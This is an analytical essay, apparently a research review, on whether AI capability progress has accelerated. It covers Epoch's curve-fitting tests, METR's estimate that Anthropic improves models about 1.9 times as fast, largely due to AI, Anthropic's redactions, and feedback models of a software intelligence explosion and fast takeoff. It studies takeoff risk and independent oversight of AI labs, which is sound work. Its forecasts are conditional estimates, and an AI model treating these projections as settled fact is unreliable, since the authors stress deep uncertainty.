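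However, neither measure has a natural unit. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that claims about the size of an improvement need a scale on which each step represents the same amount of capability, as a degree does for temperature, and that no such scale exists for AI. The same progress since 2024 appears as a steady rise on the ECI and as exponential growth in task length, and nobody can say which is closer to the growth of "true" capability. This objection is strongest against claims of gradual acceleration, because changing the scale can bend a straight line into a curve. It is weaker against a sudden change of pace in 2024 that appears on two different scales, because a smooth change of scale can't put a sharp corner in a straight line.

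A high score on the index also doesn't mean a model can do a particular job. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models in November on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

### Epoch's test for acceleration

Noisy data can usually be fitted with a curve that bends upwards. To reduce the risk of mistaking noise for acceleration, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) judged curves by how well they predicted the results of models they had not been fitted to. It used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index from WeirdML V2, a test in which models write machine-learning code for unusual problems.

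It fitted eight types of curve to each measure. The simplest was a straight line, which means constant progress on the ECI and a constant doubling time on METR's measure. Another type used two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. The steepest was a hyperbola,

*y* = *a* + *b*/(*t*₀ − *t*)

which goes to infinity at a definite date, *t*₀, and so represents a literal singularity. For the ECI, Epoch first fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and measured its errors over the next six months. It then added one more model to the fitted data and repeated the test until the data ran out. A curve that bends to follow random bumps in the past does badly on this test.

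Epoch's main conclusions held when it repeated the analysis in several other ways. It ran the analysis once with only record-setting models and once with only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A third version filled in values for the days between releases, so that more frequent launches wouldn't look like faster progress. To check the ranking of the curves, Epoch dropped individual models or blocks of days and compared the errors again.

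Three of the four measures showed strong evidence that progress had sped up since 2023. Fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions across the measures. Reasoning models started higher, and their scores then rose two to three times as fast. But several other accelerating curves also predicted well on individual measures, so the study doesn't establish the exact growth rate or the shape of the acceleration.

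WeirdML V2, which gives models only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change. The three measures that did accelerate are concentrated in mathematics and programming, where training with checkable rewards works best. The study is therefore good evidence of faster progress in those areas, but much weaker evidence of it in general.

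Epoch can't separate the effect of training models to reason from the effects of using more computation per answer and more reinforcement learning, because developers began all three at about the same time. Epoch also decided with hindsight to split models into reasoning models and others. Testing on later data protects against curves that are too flexible, but it doesn't show that a forecaster in early 2024 would have known to expect a break.

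### A one-time boost or a lasting rise

A new training method could raise models' ability once without changing the growth rate, or it could raise the growth rate permanently. For a while, the two are hard to tell apart. Suppose an index stands at 130 and has been rising 8 points a year. A one-time boost adds 7 points to the first year's gain, and then the index goes back to rising 8 points a year. With a lasting rise, it gains 15 points every year. The last column shows a feedback loop, in which each year's gain is a third larger than the year before.

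| | Old trend | One-time boost | Lasting rise | Feedback loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 130 | 130 | 130 | 130 |
| After 1 year | 138 | 145 | 145 | 145 |
| After 2 years | 146 | 153 | 160 | 165 |
| After 3 years | 154 | 161 | 175 | 192 |

After one year, the last three columns are identical. After 18 months, the boost and the lasting rise differ by only 3.5 points, a gap that a single unusually good or bad model could hide. By the end of the third year, they are 14 points apart. The ECI rose at its faster pace from April 2024 to September 2026, nearly two and a half years, so a boost that ended within a year is no longer a plausible explanation.

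The argument that reinforcement learning gave progress a temporary boost is harder to test, because a temporary boost would look like a lasting one until reinforcement learning's share of computation stopped growing. Models would keep their gains even after progress slowed. If time horizons doubled every three and a half months for two years, instead of every seven, they would end up about 11 times as long as on the old trend, or two years ahead of it.

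Judging by the 2026 figures, horizons probably did not return to the old pace of doubling every seven months at the start of that year, though the change of tasks makes the comparison imprecise. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5.3 hours in November 2025, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra a little over nine months later. Doubling every seven months would have given Astra a horizon of about 13 hours, and doubling every four months would have given about 27. METR reported about 40. Even starting from 12 hours, the top of METR's interval for Opus 4.5, doubling every seven months gives only about 30. A slowdown in 2027 is still quite possible.

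The same ambiguity arises when looking at a single company. Mowshowitz accepts that data from Anthropic's public models alone could fit a one-time jump at Mythos with no change in the underlying rate of progress, but he thinks data from its unreleased models rule this out.

### What a faster trend implies for takeoff

With steady exponential growth, the doubling time stays the same however capable the models become. In a feedback loop strong enough to cause a takeoff, better models shorten the next doubling. If the first doubling took four months and each later one took three quarters as long as the one before, the next two would take 3 and 2.25 months, and any number of doublings would fit within 16 months. Some practical limit would stop the process before then, but its early stages would look quite different from a steady trend.

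The public data look more like a single speedup than a series of ever-shorter doubling times. The doubling time for METR's time horizons fell from about seven months to about three or four around 2024 and has stayed in that range. The introduction of reasoning models explains the timing well. AI agents were probably too weak to have caused the speedup themselves, since o1, released in December 2024, had a time horizon of only about 40 minutes.

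But a steady trend doesn't rule out a feedback loop. Growing help from AI could be keeping progress steady as research problems get harder or growth in computing power slows. A loop might also be too weak at first to show in the data, or its effects might appear in unreleased models before public ones. In Epoch's study, some accelerating curves fit the data well enough that continued acceleration remains possible.

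AI could also become very capable soon without a fast takeoff. If time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months from a 40-hour work week in September 2026, they would reach a 2,000-hour work year in about 20 months, or by May 2028. This forecast assumes only that the present trend continues, without any feedback, although it applies to checkable tasks and a 50% success rate.

METR has proposed a measure that bears more directly on whether AI can speed up its own development. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI agent and a human researcher achieve the same improvement. METR tried it on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, where people spend about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. Six models, each with up to $10,000 to spend, had horizons between $0 and about $3,300. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1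 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 cut the training time by about 1% and Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%. METR published these results in July, before GPT-6 Astra, and they cover too few models to show a trend.

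## How much of the speed-up AI itself causes: METR's study of Anthropic

Public scores show how fast models improve, but not why. Measuring AI's contribution requires a company's internal records, and METR spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's in the second half of 2026. METR estimated that the pace of improvement had doubled, mostly because of AI, and this estimate led the AI Futures Project to bring its forecasts forward. METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November, after Anthropic had removed most of the key evidence.

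### METR's estimate

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), their work was the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

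The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. AECI probably draws on more benchmarks than the original index, according to a discussion on Todd's blog. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, puts the new trend at 29 points a year. Together, these figures imply an earlier trend of about 15 points a year.

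METR's overall judgement is less precise than that interval. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks is around twice as fast as it was between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if it were nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Members of the team also disagreed, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

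METR guesses that AI causes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic is progressing at the estimated 1.9 times its old rate, the extra speed is 0.9 times the old rate, of which AI adds 0.72 and other causes add 0.18. Without AI's contribution, Anthropic would be progressing at 1.18 times its old rate, so AI makes progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be (1.9/1.18). The same calculation gives about 1.4 and 2.1 for the ends of the confidence interval. These figures all depend on the 80% guess, which METR calls substantially uncertain.

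Anthropic's researchers told METR that they use AI mainly as an assistant. METR found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training, though it saw signs that "fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon." So AI is already speeding up AI research, but the full automation that recent writers treat as the start of a takeoff has not happened.

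### Why METR ruled out training compute

Developers use more computation to train models every year, which would improve the models even without help from AI. But steady growth in compute can't explain a change of pace, because multiplying training compute by the same factor tends to add a similar number of points on indexes like AECI each time.

Compute could explain the acceleration only if its own growth had sped up. If compute had been growing fourfold a year and was the only source of progress, it would have had to grow about 14-fold a year (4^1.9) to make scores rise 1.9 times as fast. If better methods had also been contributing at a steady rate, compute would have had to grow even faster. A change that large would be hard to miss in Anthropic's figures for training compute in each domain, which METR had. METR said it was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause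 the acceleration.

Some of the speed-up could still have causes other than AI. Anthropic could have hired more researchers, given them more compute for experiments, or found a better training method without AI's help. METR thinks that such factors probably influenced the first part of the acceleration, in late 2025, and that AI's contribution has grown since. The 80% is a guess, unlike the measured 1.9, because nobody can observe what Anthropic would have achieved over the same months without AI.

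### How far the figure depends on METR's choices

METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the choice of analysis, according to Bot Mutiny. At 1.1, there would be hardly any acceleration to explain. Including models from all developers lowers the estimate from 1.9 to 1.4, for which METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier progress may have been understated, which would make 1.9 too high, or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make their scores less reliable than Anthropic's.

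The main evidence against a one-time jump at Claude Mythos comes from models that Anthropic has not released, including three that METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. The training runs for these three ended between July and October 2026.

They don't rule out a jump combined with a smaller acceleration. After replotting METR's chart, dprkay found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate also fits the data quite well. The new pace would be about 25 points a year, and the jump would account for the rest of the apparent rise. This is an amateur analysis of a few points, but the distinction matters for forecasts because a jump doesn't repeat every year.

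The comparison also requires dating all models the same way. If older models were dated by their release and unreleased ones by the end of training, two months before release, the last year would appear to contain 14 months of progress. An unchanged pace would then look about 1.17 times as fast, far too little to explain a doubling.

According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also notes that AECI may exaggerate the real improvement because it measures tasks that are easy to check. Growth between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast. There is fairly good evidence that Anthropic has sped up, but weaker evidence that its pace has fully doubled.

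### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic could redact any information that wasn't public. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Mowshowitz notes that the removed evidence included the analysis of bottlenecks, which might stop progress from accelerating further.

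Outsiders can therefore examine the AECI trend, but not most of the evidence METR relied on to interpret it. Even with full access, METR's and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to combine that evidence, because much of it had several plausible interpretations. METR concedes that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended them more fully in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the causes of the speed-up were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them might give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster and so increase the risks METR was worried about. He accepted that the redactions made METR's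 work harder to check, and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its progress in the following weeks, including where it stands against its safety policy.

The safety argument is reasonable, because a method that doubles one company's pace could do the same for its rivals. But the public doesn't have to depend on a single evaluator for that reason. A second group could examine the same records under the same terms and publish only its estimate and whether it agreed with METR's. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's more forceful suggestion that Congress subpoena the company.

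The redactions also make it hard to compare Anthropic with its competitors. Naam complains that Anthropic has not released internal data as detailed as OpenAI's and Google's, which he used to show that AI does worse on real work than on benchmarks. METR's estimate and his sceptical argument therefore rest mostly on evidence from different companies.

### Anthropic's own figures and its threshold

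Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions the company takes as its models become more capable, has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. The 2025 version defined the threshold in terms of effective compute, which combines the computation used in training with improvements in how efficiently developers use it. AI would meet the threshold if it could make effective compute grow as much in one year as it had in two average years between early 2018 and early 2024. Anthropic put the earlier rate at about 35-fold a year, so the threshold was roughly 1,000-fold (35²) in one year.

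In August 2026 Anthropic reported that AI was making its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe AI had doubled the pace, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). In September it still found no sustained doubling. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released that month, put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, as Mowshowitz notes, and the card for Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7 times. METR attributes the difference between 1.7 and its own estimate of 1.9 to the newer, unreleased models in its data.

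These statements can be reconciled because they make different comparisons. METR's 1.9 is the ratio of Anthropic's current rate of progress to its past rate, and it includes the effect of everything that has changed. Anthropic's August statement compares research with AI to the same research without it. If AI causes 80% of the acceleration, the ratio for that comparison is about 1.6, so the August statement could still have been true in October. "Sustained" is also a demanding condition, because a few strong models might be a temporary burst.

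METR was less willing than Anthropic to assume that the company had not yet reached its thresholds. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said it was plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks that Anthropic has now crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold too. In the filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic warned investors that it might imminently meet that threshold.

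Whether the threshold has been met depends partly on the comparison period. METR compares the present with March 2024 to October 2025, when models were already improving quickly. The 2025 policy used an earlier period. On the public index, progress before April 2024 was only about half as fast as afterwards, so doubling the older rate is a much easier standard to meet on that index, though benchmark points and effective compute are not interchangeable.

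Epoch AI's public index has risen at a fairly steady rate since 2024. Its trend follows the best score from any company, so Anthropic could speed up and catch up with a competitor without making the trend steeper. The index also includes only released models, so Anthropic's newest models can't affect it until they are public. If those models really are on a trend of 29 points a year, Anthropic's released models should eventually gain about 7 points more every six months than on the old trend. If they don't, and Anthropic isn't holding its best models back, METR's estimate was probably too high.

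### Code, automation and staff estimates

Other evidence from inside Anthropic suggests a larger effect, but most of it measures activity rather than progress. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 the company's engineers each contributed eight times as many lines of code per day as before. It adds that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity and not quality.

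Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR tried to work out what the eightfold increase implies for research. He assumed that each line was as good and as concise as those written before 2025, and found that standard economic models all gave a researcher uplift above 2 from coding agents alone. One common type of model shows how this can happen. Suppose research output depends on code and other work in the form

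output = code^*s* × other work^(1 − *s*)

where *s* is the importance of code. If *s* is one third and the other work doesn't change, eight times as much code doubles output, since 8^(1/3) = 2. But if the new code is twice as long-winded, it is worth only four times as much as the old code, and output rises by a factor of about 1.6. Other people at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

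Anthropic's automation index, published in September 2026, estimates how much of the company's AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. The estimated share rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the underlying ratings, so errors in those ratings would affect the estimates.

Even an accurate index would not measure speed. Suppose Claude leads 26% of the work, measured by the time people would need, and does it instantly, while everything else takes as long as before. The whole job then takes 74% of the original time, so it is about 1.35 times as fast. A larger speed-up would require AI to help with the other 74% too, which fits METR's finding that people still use it mainly as an assistant. Claude's share could also rise without any speed-up, if it mostly led extra experiments that people would not otherwise have considered worth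 running.

The largest estimate comes from Anthropic's staff, in informal Slack polls and interviews. In October, users of the company's most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as without AI. A few months earlier, users of Mythos 5 had reported about half that figure. METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into them and faster individuals don't speed up a whole company by the same factor.

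A simple average of such answers can mislead even if every answer is correct. Suppose one engineer becomes 22 times as fast and another twice as fast, for an average of 12. If each project needs equal amounts of work from both, one after the other, it gets done only about 3.7 times as fast.

Research also needs compute, which AI assistance doesn't supply. If labour and compute mattered equally, and progress rose with the square root of each, staff who got 12 times as much done with the same compute would make progress about 3.5 times as fast. Making progress 1.6 times as fast would require a labour uplift of only about 2.6 times. The square-root relationship is an assumption, but it illustrates how a large labour uplift can produce only a modest acceleration.

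### Why people misjudge the help they get

Workers asked about their productivity have to imagine how long a task would have taken without AI. They can easily remember the afternoon an agent fixed a bug in minutes and forget the hours they spent reviewing bad code. They may also count work they would never have done by hand, such as a polished chart for a routine meeting. As they get used to AI, they have fewer recent tasks done without it to use as a comparison.

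METR's first developer trial, in early 2025, measured this error. METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who listed 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. The developers took 19% longer with AI, although they had expected it to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%.

That result is weak evidence about the models of late 2026, which are far more capable, but it is good evidence that sincere and skilled people can get even the direction of the effect wrong. *wunan's Shortform* cited METR's finding when doubting an earlier Anthropic system card in which heavy users reported a median uplift of 2 and a mean above 3.

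METR raised similar problems with Anthropic's surveys in the spring. In its review of the company's February risk report, METR (2026) criticized a staff survey for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR accepted the report's conclusion that Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research, but only because other evidence supported it. It warned that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. METR believes it found such acceleration six months later.

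METR began another developer trial in August 2025 and had results by February 2026. Developers who had taken part in the first trial now finished tasks in an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits in 4% less. Both estimates were uncertain enough that AI may have made no difference. But METR thought the real benefit was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join the trial, and between 30% and 50% of those who joined said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

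This kind of selection can hide most of a benefit. Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest. AI then saves 25% of the total time. If the developer keeps four of the five tasks that AI speeds up out of the trial, only six tasks remain, and AI appears to save about 8%. As AI becomes more useful, fewer people will be willing to work without it, so this type of trial will understate its value more.

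Faster coding also matters less if people still have to make the important decisions. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, by Kirgis and colleagues (2026), tested agents on questions from two unpublished research papers, so the agents could not have seen the answers. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome. Two cases can't establish a success rate, and Anthropic's internal models are newer. Still, the results are consistent with METR's finding that AI speeds up people's research but can't yet do the most important parts alone.

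### What a controlled trial would settle

A better trial would assign AI to whole projects instead of single tasks. Suppose Anthropic listed 40 research projects, each meant to reduce the compute needed to reach a given score. It would choose 20 at random to use its newest model, and the other 20 would use the best model from October 2025, when the acceleration began. Both groups would get the same amount of compute, and judges who didn't know which model a team had used would score the results after three months.

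Because Anthropic would choose the projects before assigning the models, teams couldn't hold back the projects they most wanted to use the new model for. Teams would also be more willing to work with an older model than with none. If the first group made about 1.6 times as much progress, METR's guess about AI's contribution would look roughly right. If it made only 1.1 times as much, most of the acceleration would have to come from something else. If it made three times as much, METR would have underestimated AI's effect.

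The trial would still miss some effects. Teams with the older model could benefit from discoveries that other teams made with the newer one, which would shrink the measured difference. Fixing the amount of compute could also hide a benefit if AI were especially good at using additional compute. The main obstacle is that Anthropic would have to slow down 20 of its own projects for three months while its competitors carried on.

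## Whether the speed-up would compound

If METR is right, Anthropic now improves its models about 1.9 times as fast as it used to, mostly thanks to AI. A software intelligence explosion would also require the pace to keep rising on the same hardware, with each improvement in AI bringing the next one sooner. Better AI gets more research done, but researchers find the easiest improvements first, so each new one takes more work than the last. Whether progress would compound depends on which effect is stronger.

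### The feedback model

Economists often summarize the balance between these effects with a number, *r*, which is how many times software efficiency doubles when the total research ever put into AI software doubles. Software efficiency means how much ability developers get from a given amount of computation. Doubling the total research makes software four times as efficient if *r* is 2, but only about 1.4 times as efficient if *r* is 0.5.

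Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of hardware. Each time software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can do twice as much research per month. But the next doubling of efficiency needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the last one did. Dividing the extra work by the extra speed gives

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(1/*r* − 1)

The table starts from a first doubling of six months. Ten doublings would make software about 1,000 times as efficient.

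| *r* | First three doublings | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6, 4.2 and 3.0 months | About 20 months |
| 1.2 | 6, 5.3 and 4.8 months | About 3 years |
| 1 | 6, 6 and 6 months | 5 years |
| 0.5 | 6, 12 and 24 months | About 500 years |

With an *r* of 2, an infinite number of doublings would take about 20 months. Real software must reach some limit before then, because every program needs some computation to do useful work. Progress accelerates until it nears that limit if *r* is above 1, and slows down if *r* is below 1, even with AI doing all the work.

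The speed of a takeoff depends on both *r* and how fast research is going when AI takes it over from people, so an *r* above 1 doesn't guarantee a fast takeoff. With an *r* of 1.2, ten doublings take about three years if the first one takes six months. If automation cut the first doubling to two months, all ten would take about 13 months.

The model so far leaves out experiments. Researchers have to test their ideas, and tests use chips that AI labour can't replace. A common way to include this is

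research output = labour^*a* × experiment compute^(1 − *a*)

where *a*, between 0 and 1, is the weight of labour. On fixed hardware only labour grows, so doubling it raises output by a factor of 2^*a*. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/*r* − *a*) times as long as the one before, and progress accelerates only if *r* is above 1/*a*. If labour and compute have equal weights, *r* must exceed 2. An *r* of exactly 2, which produced an explosion in the table, would give a steady six months per doubling. An *r* of 1.2 would give 6, 7.6 and 9.5 months.

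### Estimates of *r*

Researchers can estimate *r* from history by comparing how fast software efficiency has grown with how fast research input has grown. If both grow at steady rates,

*r* = ln(yearly growth factor of efficiency) / ln(yearly growth factor of research input)

One early estimate came from *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report by Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI. It put the doubling time of language models' efficiency at about six months, a compromise between about eight months for training (95% interval: 5 to 14 months) and about four months for the cost of running a model. The report concluded that software was probably improving faster than research effort was growing, which puts *r* above 1. But it measured research effort by the number of human researchers, which overestimates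 *r* if companies' experiment compute grew faster than their staff.

Economists led by Tom Cunningham of METR collected later estimates of software progress in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026). They assumed that research input had been tripling every year, because leading companies' staff had grown two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. The first two columns below show estimates they cite, and the third applies the formula to each.

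| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | What the estimate covers | Implied *r* |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Initial training, small models | 0.4 |
| 2.5-fold | Initial training, the largest models | 0.8 |
| 3-fold | Initial training | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold | The whole development process | 1.1 |
| 10-fold | The whole development process | 2.1 |

Cunningham and colleagues use the middle row, which puts *r* exactly at the boundary between progress that speeds up and progress that slows down. The full range of estimates includes both outcomes. If experiments matter as much as labour, only the highest estimate is enough for acceleration, and barely so.

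The denominator is also uncertain. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research input has recently grown faster than threefold a year, *r* is lower than in the table. Outsiders can't check whether it has, because the companies don't publish how they divide their research spending between people, experiments and running AI. Past values of *r* may also be a poor guide to future ones, since the remaining improvements could be much harder or easier to find.

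### Cotra's calculation

METR's report allows a different approach, which starts from the observed speed-up and works back to AI's effect on researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, published such a calculation the day after the report. She works at METR but had no part in the study and had not seen the redacted evidence. Her calculation has three steps:

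1. Overall progress comes from better software and from more training compute. The growth of training compute hadn't sped up, so software must have supplied all the extra progress. If software used to supply half of all progress, it has to improve three times as fast to double the total (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 = 2). If it used to supply two thirds, 2.5 times is enough. Cotra uses 2 to 3 times, to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it.
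2. Better software comes from labour and experiment compute. With equal weights, output rises with the square root of labour, so labour must have increased by the square of the speed-up, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements faster. Hiring used to make up for this, but the number of human researchers is still growing at about its old rate, so AI has to help more and more just to hold the new pace. After several months of faster progress, Cotra puts the necessary labour uplift at about 10 times.

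She suggests picturing the speed-up as each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside, rather than as ten times as many staff. Ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one, so she doubts that Anthropic could have sped up this much by hiring.

The result depends heavily on the equal weights in the second step. With a weight of *a* on labour, the required uplift is the software speed-up raised to the power 1/*a*:

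| Weight of labour | Uplift if software improves twice as fast | Uplift if software improves three times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 2.8 times | 5.2 times |
| 1/2 | 4 times | 9 times |
| 1/3 | 8 times | 27 times |

Cotra notes that her figure of 10 is close to the 12-fold uplift that Anthropic's staff report. This agreement is weaker support than it looks, because METR itself gives those reports very little weight and other choices of *a* would have produced 5 or 30. Her figure also depends on the starting point. If AI makes overall progress only 1.6 times as fast, as METR's guess about its share implies, software must improve 1.9 to 2.2 times as fast, and the uplift from the second step is about 4 to 5.

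Cotra's naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year if AI keeps speeding up researchers more as it improves and the acceleration compounds. A simple example shows the effect of compounding. Over the past year, Anthropic made about as much progress as it would have made in two years at the old rate, and its pace doubled. Suppose the pace doubles again with every further two years' worth of progress. The next two years' worth would take about nine months and the two after that about four, so four years' worth would take 13 months. If the pace stayed at twice the old rate, the same progress would take 24 months.

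The example assumes that each further stretch of progress will increase the pace by as much as the last one did. But one observed doubling is very little evidence that the pace will keep doubling, especially if part of it was a one-time jump. The example also ignores any bottleneck that would limit progress only at a higher speed. Cotra calls the extrapolation naive, and it is best read as showing how soon superintelligence could come if nothing slows progress.

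### Davidson's three stages

People concluded from METR's report that AI will take over AI research sooner than expected and that progress will then keep accelerating. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson of Forethought considers the report strong evidence for the first conclusion and moderate evidence for the second. He divides the feedback loop into three stages and assesses the report's evidence on each.

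In the first stage, more capable AI supplies more research labour. Davidson now thinks this effect is much stronger than he used to, because Anthropic's models supplied so much extra labour after gaining only about two years' worth of points on the capabilities index. He would have expected that much labour to require a far larger gain.

In the second stage, more labour produces more research. The compute available for experiments could limit this stage, and Davidson has changed his mind about that only slightly. He thinks compute could still limit progress to several times today's pace. The report provides no test of this because Anthropic hasn't reached such a pace.

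In the third stage, more research produces more capable AI, which is what *r* measures. Davidson thinks this stage is a bit stronger than he had thought, because some of the speed-up in late 2025 probably came from progress getting easier rather than from more effort. He adds that sceptics can't easily dismiss all three stages, because someone who doubts that AI supplied much extra labour still has to explain the faster progress. Unless hiring or experiment compute also sped up significantly, the likely explanation is that each unit of research now achieves more.

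Davidson concludes that an intelligence explosion has become more likely but that "it could still go either way." He is less confident than the AI Futures Project, and his doubts are mostly about whether an explosion would happen. Lifland and colleagues used a toy model of his to estimate how fast one would be, and they estimated that superintelligence would take around a year if a software-only explosion happens.

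Full automation would speed up progress even without an explosion. In the first version of his post, Davidson estimated that progress would be two to three times as fast. If AI took over the research when superintelligence was three years away at the old pace, tripling the pace could get there in one year, which would be a fast takeoff without any compounding. If superintelligence was 15 years away, it would take five years.

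### The finding that the loop is not yet self-sustaining

Cunningham and colleagues asked in September whether AI's help was already strong enough to keep progress accelerating without any growth in compute or human staff. Their test multiplies three numbers around the loop, and progress sustains its own acceleration if the product is above 1:

- the return to research, which is *r* and which they put at 1;
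- the proportional increase in research effort from each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index;
- the number of index points gained per unit of algorithmic efficiency, on a natural logarithmic scale, which they estimate at 6.5. Doubling efficiency therefore adds about 4.5 points.

They had almost no data on the second number, so they calculated how large it would have to be and got 1/6.5, or about 15% more research effort per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had made its research 15% more productive.

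The actual figure seems to be lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies hadn't yet shown that AI made engineers more productive. In April 2026, Anthropic's staff reported being about four times as productive with AI. Even if they were right, a fourfold gain over 16 points is only about 9% per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). This also measures individual productivity, which rises more than total research output does.

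METR's report came out two months later, but it doesn't clearly reverse this result. Suppose AI gave Anthropic's researchers no help in October 2025 and Cotra's tenfold uplift a year later, while the company's internal index rose 29 points. Each point would then add about 8% more labour, or only 4% more research if output rises with the square root of labour. But the gain per point could have been larger at the end of the year than at the beginning. Lifland and colleagues think each point has recently been adding more than the last, and Cunningham and colleagues also expect the gain per point to keep rising.

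The conclusion is sensitive to *r*. If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, *r* is about 2.1 and the threshold falls from 15% to about 7%. The 9% estimate would then exceed the threshold, though 4% still would not.

The test also describes the present, when people still direct the research. At 9% per point, doubling algorithmic efficiency raises research effort by nearly half. Under full automation, the same doubling could raise it much more. Estimates that Cunningham and colleagues cite imply that it would be equivalent to having roughly two to four times as many AI researchers on the same chips, because each one would be more capable. If the figure is four, *r* needs to exceed only 1, even if experiments matter as much as labour. So a loop that is too weak today could still become self-sustaining when AI takes over the rest of the work. The cited estimates rest on older models and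 may be out of date.

The present speed of progress is a poor guide to whether the speed-up will compound. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes compounding with a reproduction number, like the one for an epidemic. If the number is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one in the next development cycle. If it is below 1, the effects die away, though they can still add a lot to progress. Suppose every point of improvement from other sources lets AI contribute another half point, which leads to a quarter point, and so on. The total is two points, so AI has doubled the pace of progress, but the reproduction number is only 0.5 and the process never runs away. The number can also pass 1 before anyone sees progress accelerate.

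### Four possible bottlenecks

METR reported no evidence of significant bottlenecks to further progress, according to The Indian Express. Davidson notes that the finding covers only the next 12 months and that METR isn't confident about it. Anthropic removed the analysis of several bottlenecks, so outsiders have to judge how much they can infer about each one from METR's public finding.

#### Compute for experiments

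In 2024 OpenAI used only about 10% of its research compute for the final training of its models, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Most of the rest went to experiments. The strongest version of this objection is that research moves only as fast as its slowest-growing input, so extra labour barely helps unless compute also grows faster. Davidson first wrote that METR's report ruled this view out, then softened the claim to say that the report counts against the view.

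The softer wording is right because METR's public findings don't rule out extra compute for experiments. If Anthropic's experiment compute grew at its usual rate, the strongest version of the claim is hard to defend.

A milder version is easy to defend, in which experiments limit the speed-up without preventing it. Suppose a project takes eight weeks of researchers' work and two weeks of running experiments. If AI makes the researchers 2.7 times as fast, the project takes five weeks instead of ten, which doubles the pace, as at Anthropic. But even infinitely fast researchers could only cut the project to two weeks, a fivefold speed-up.

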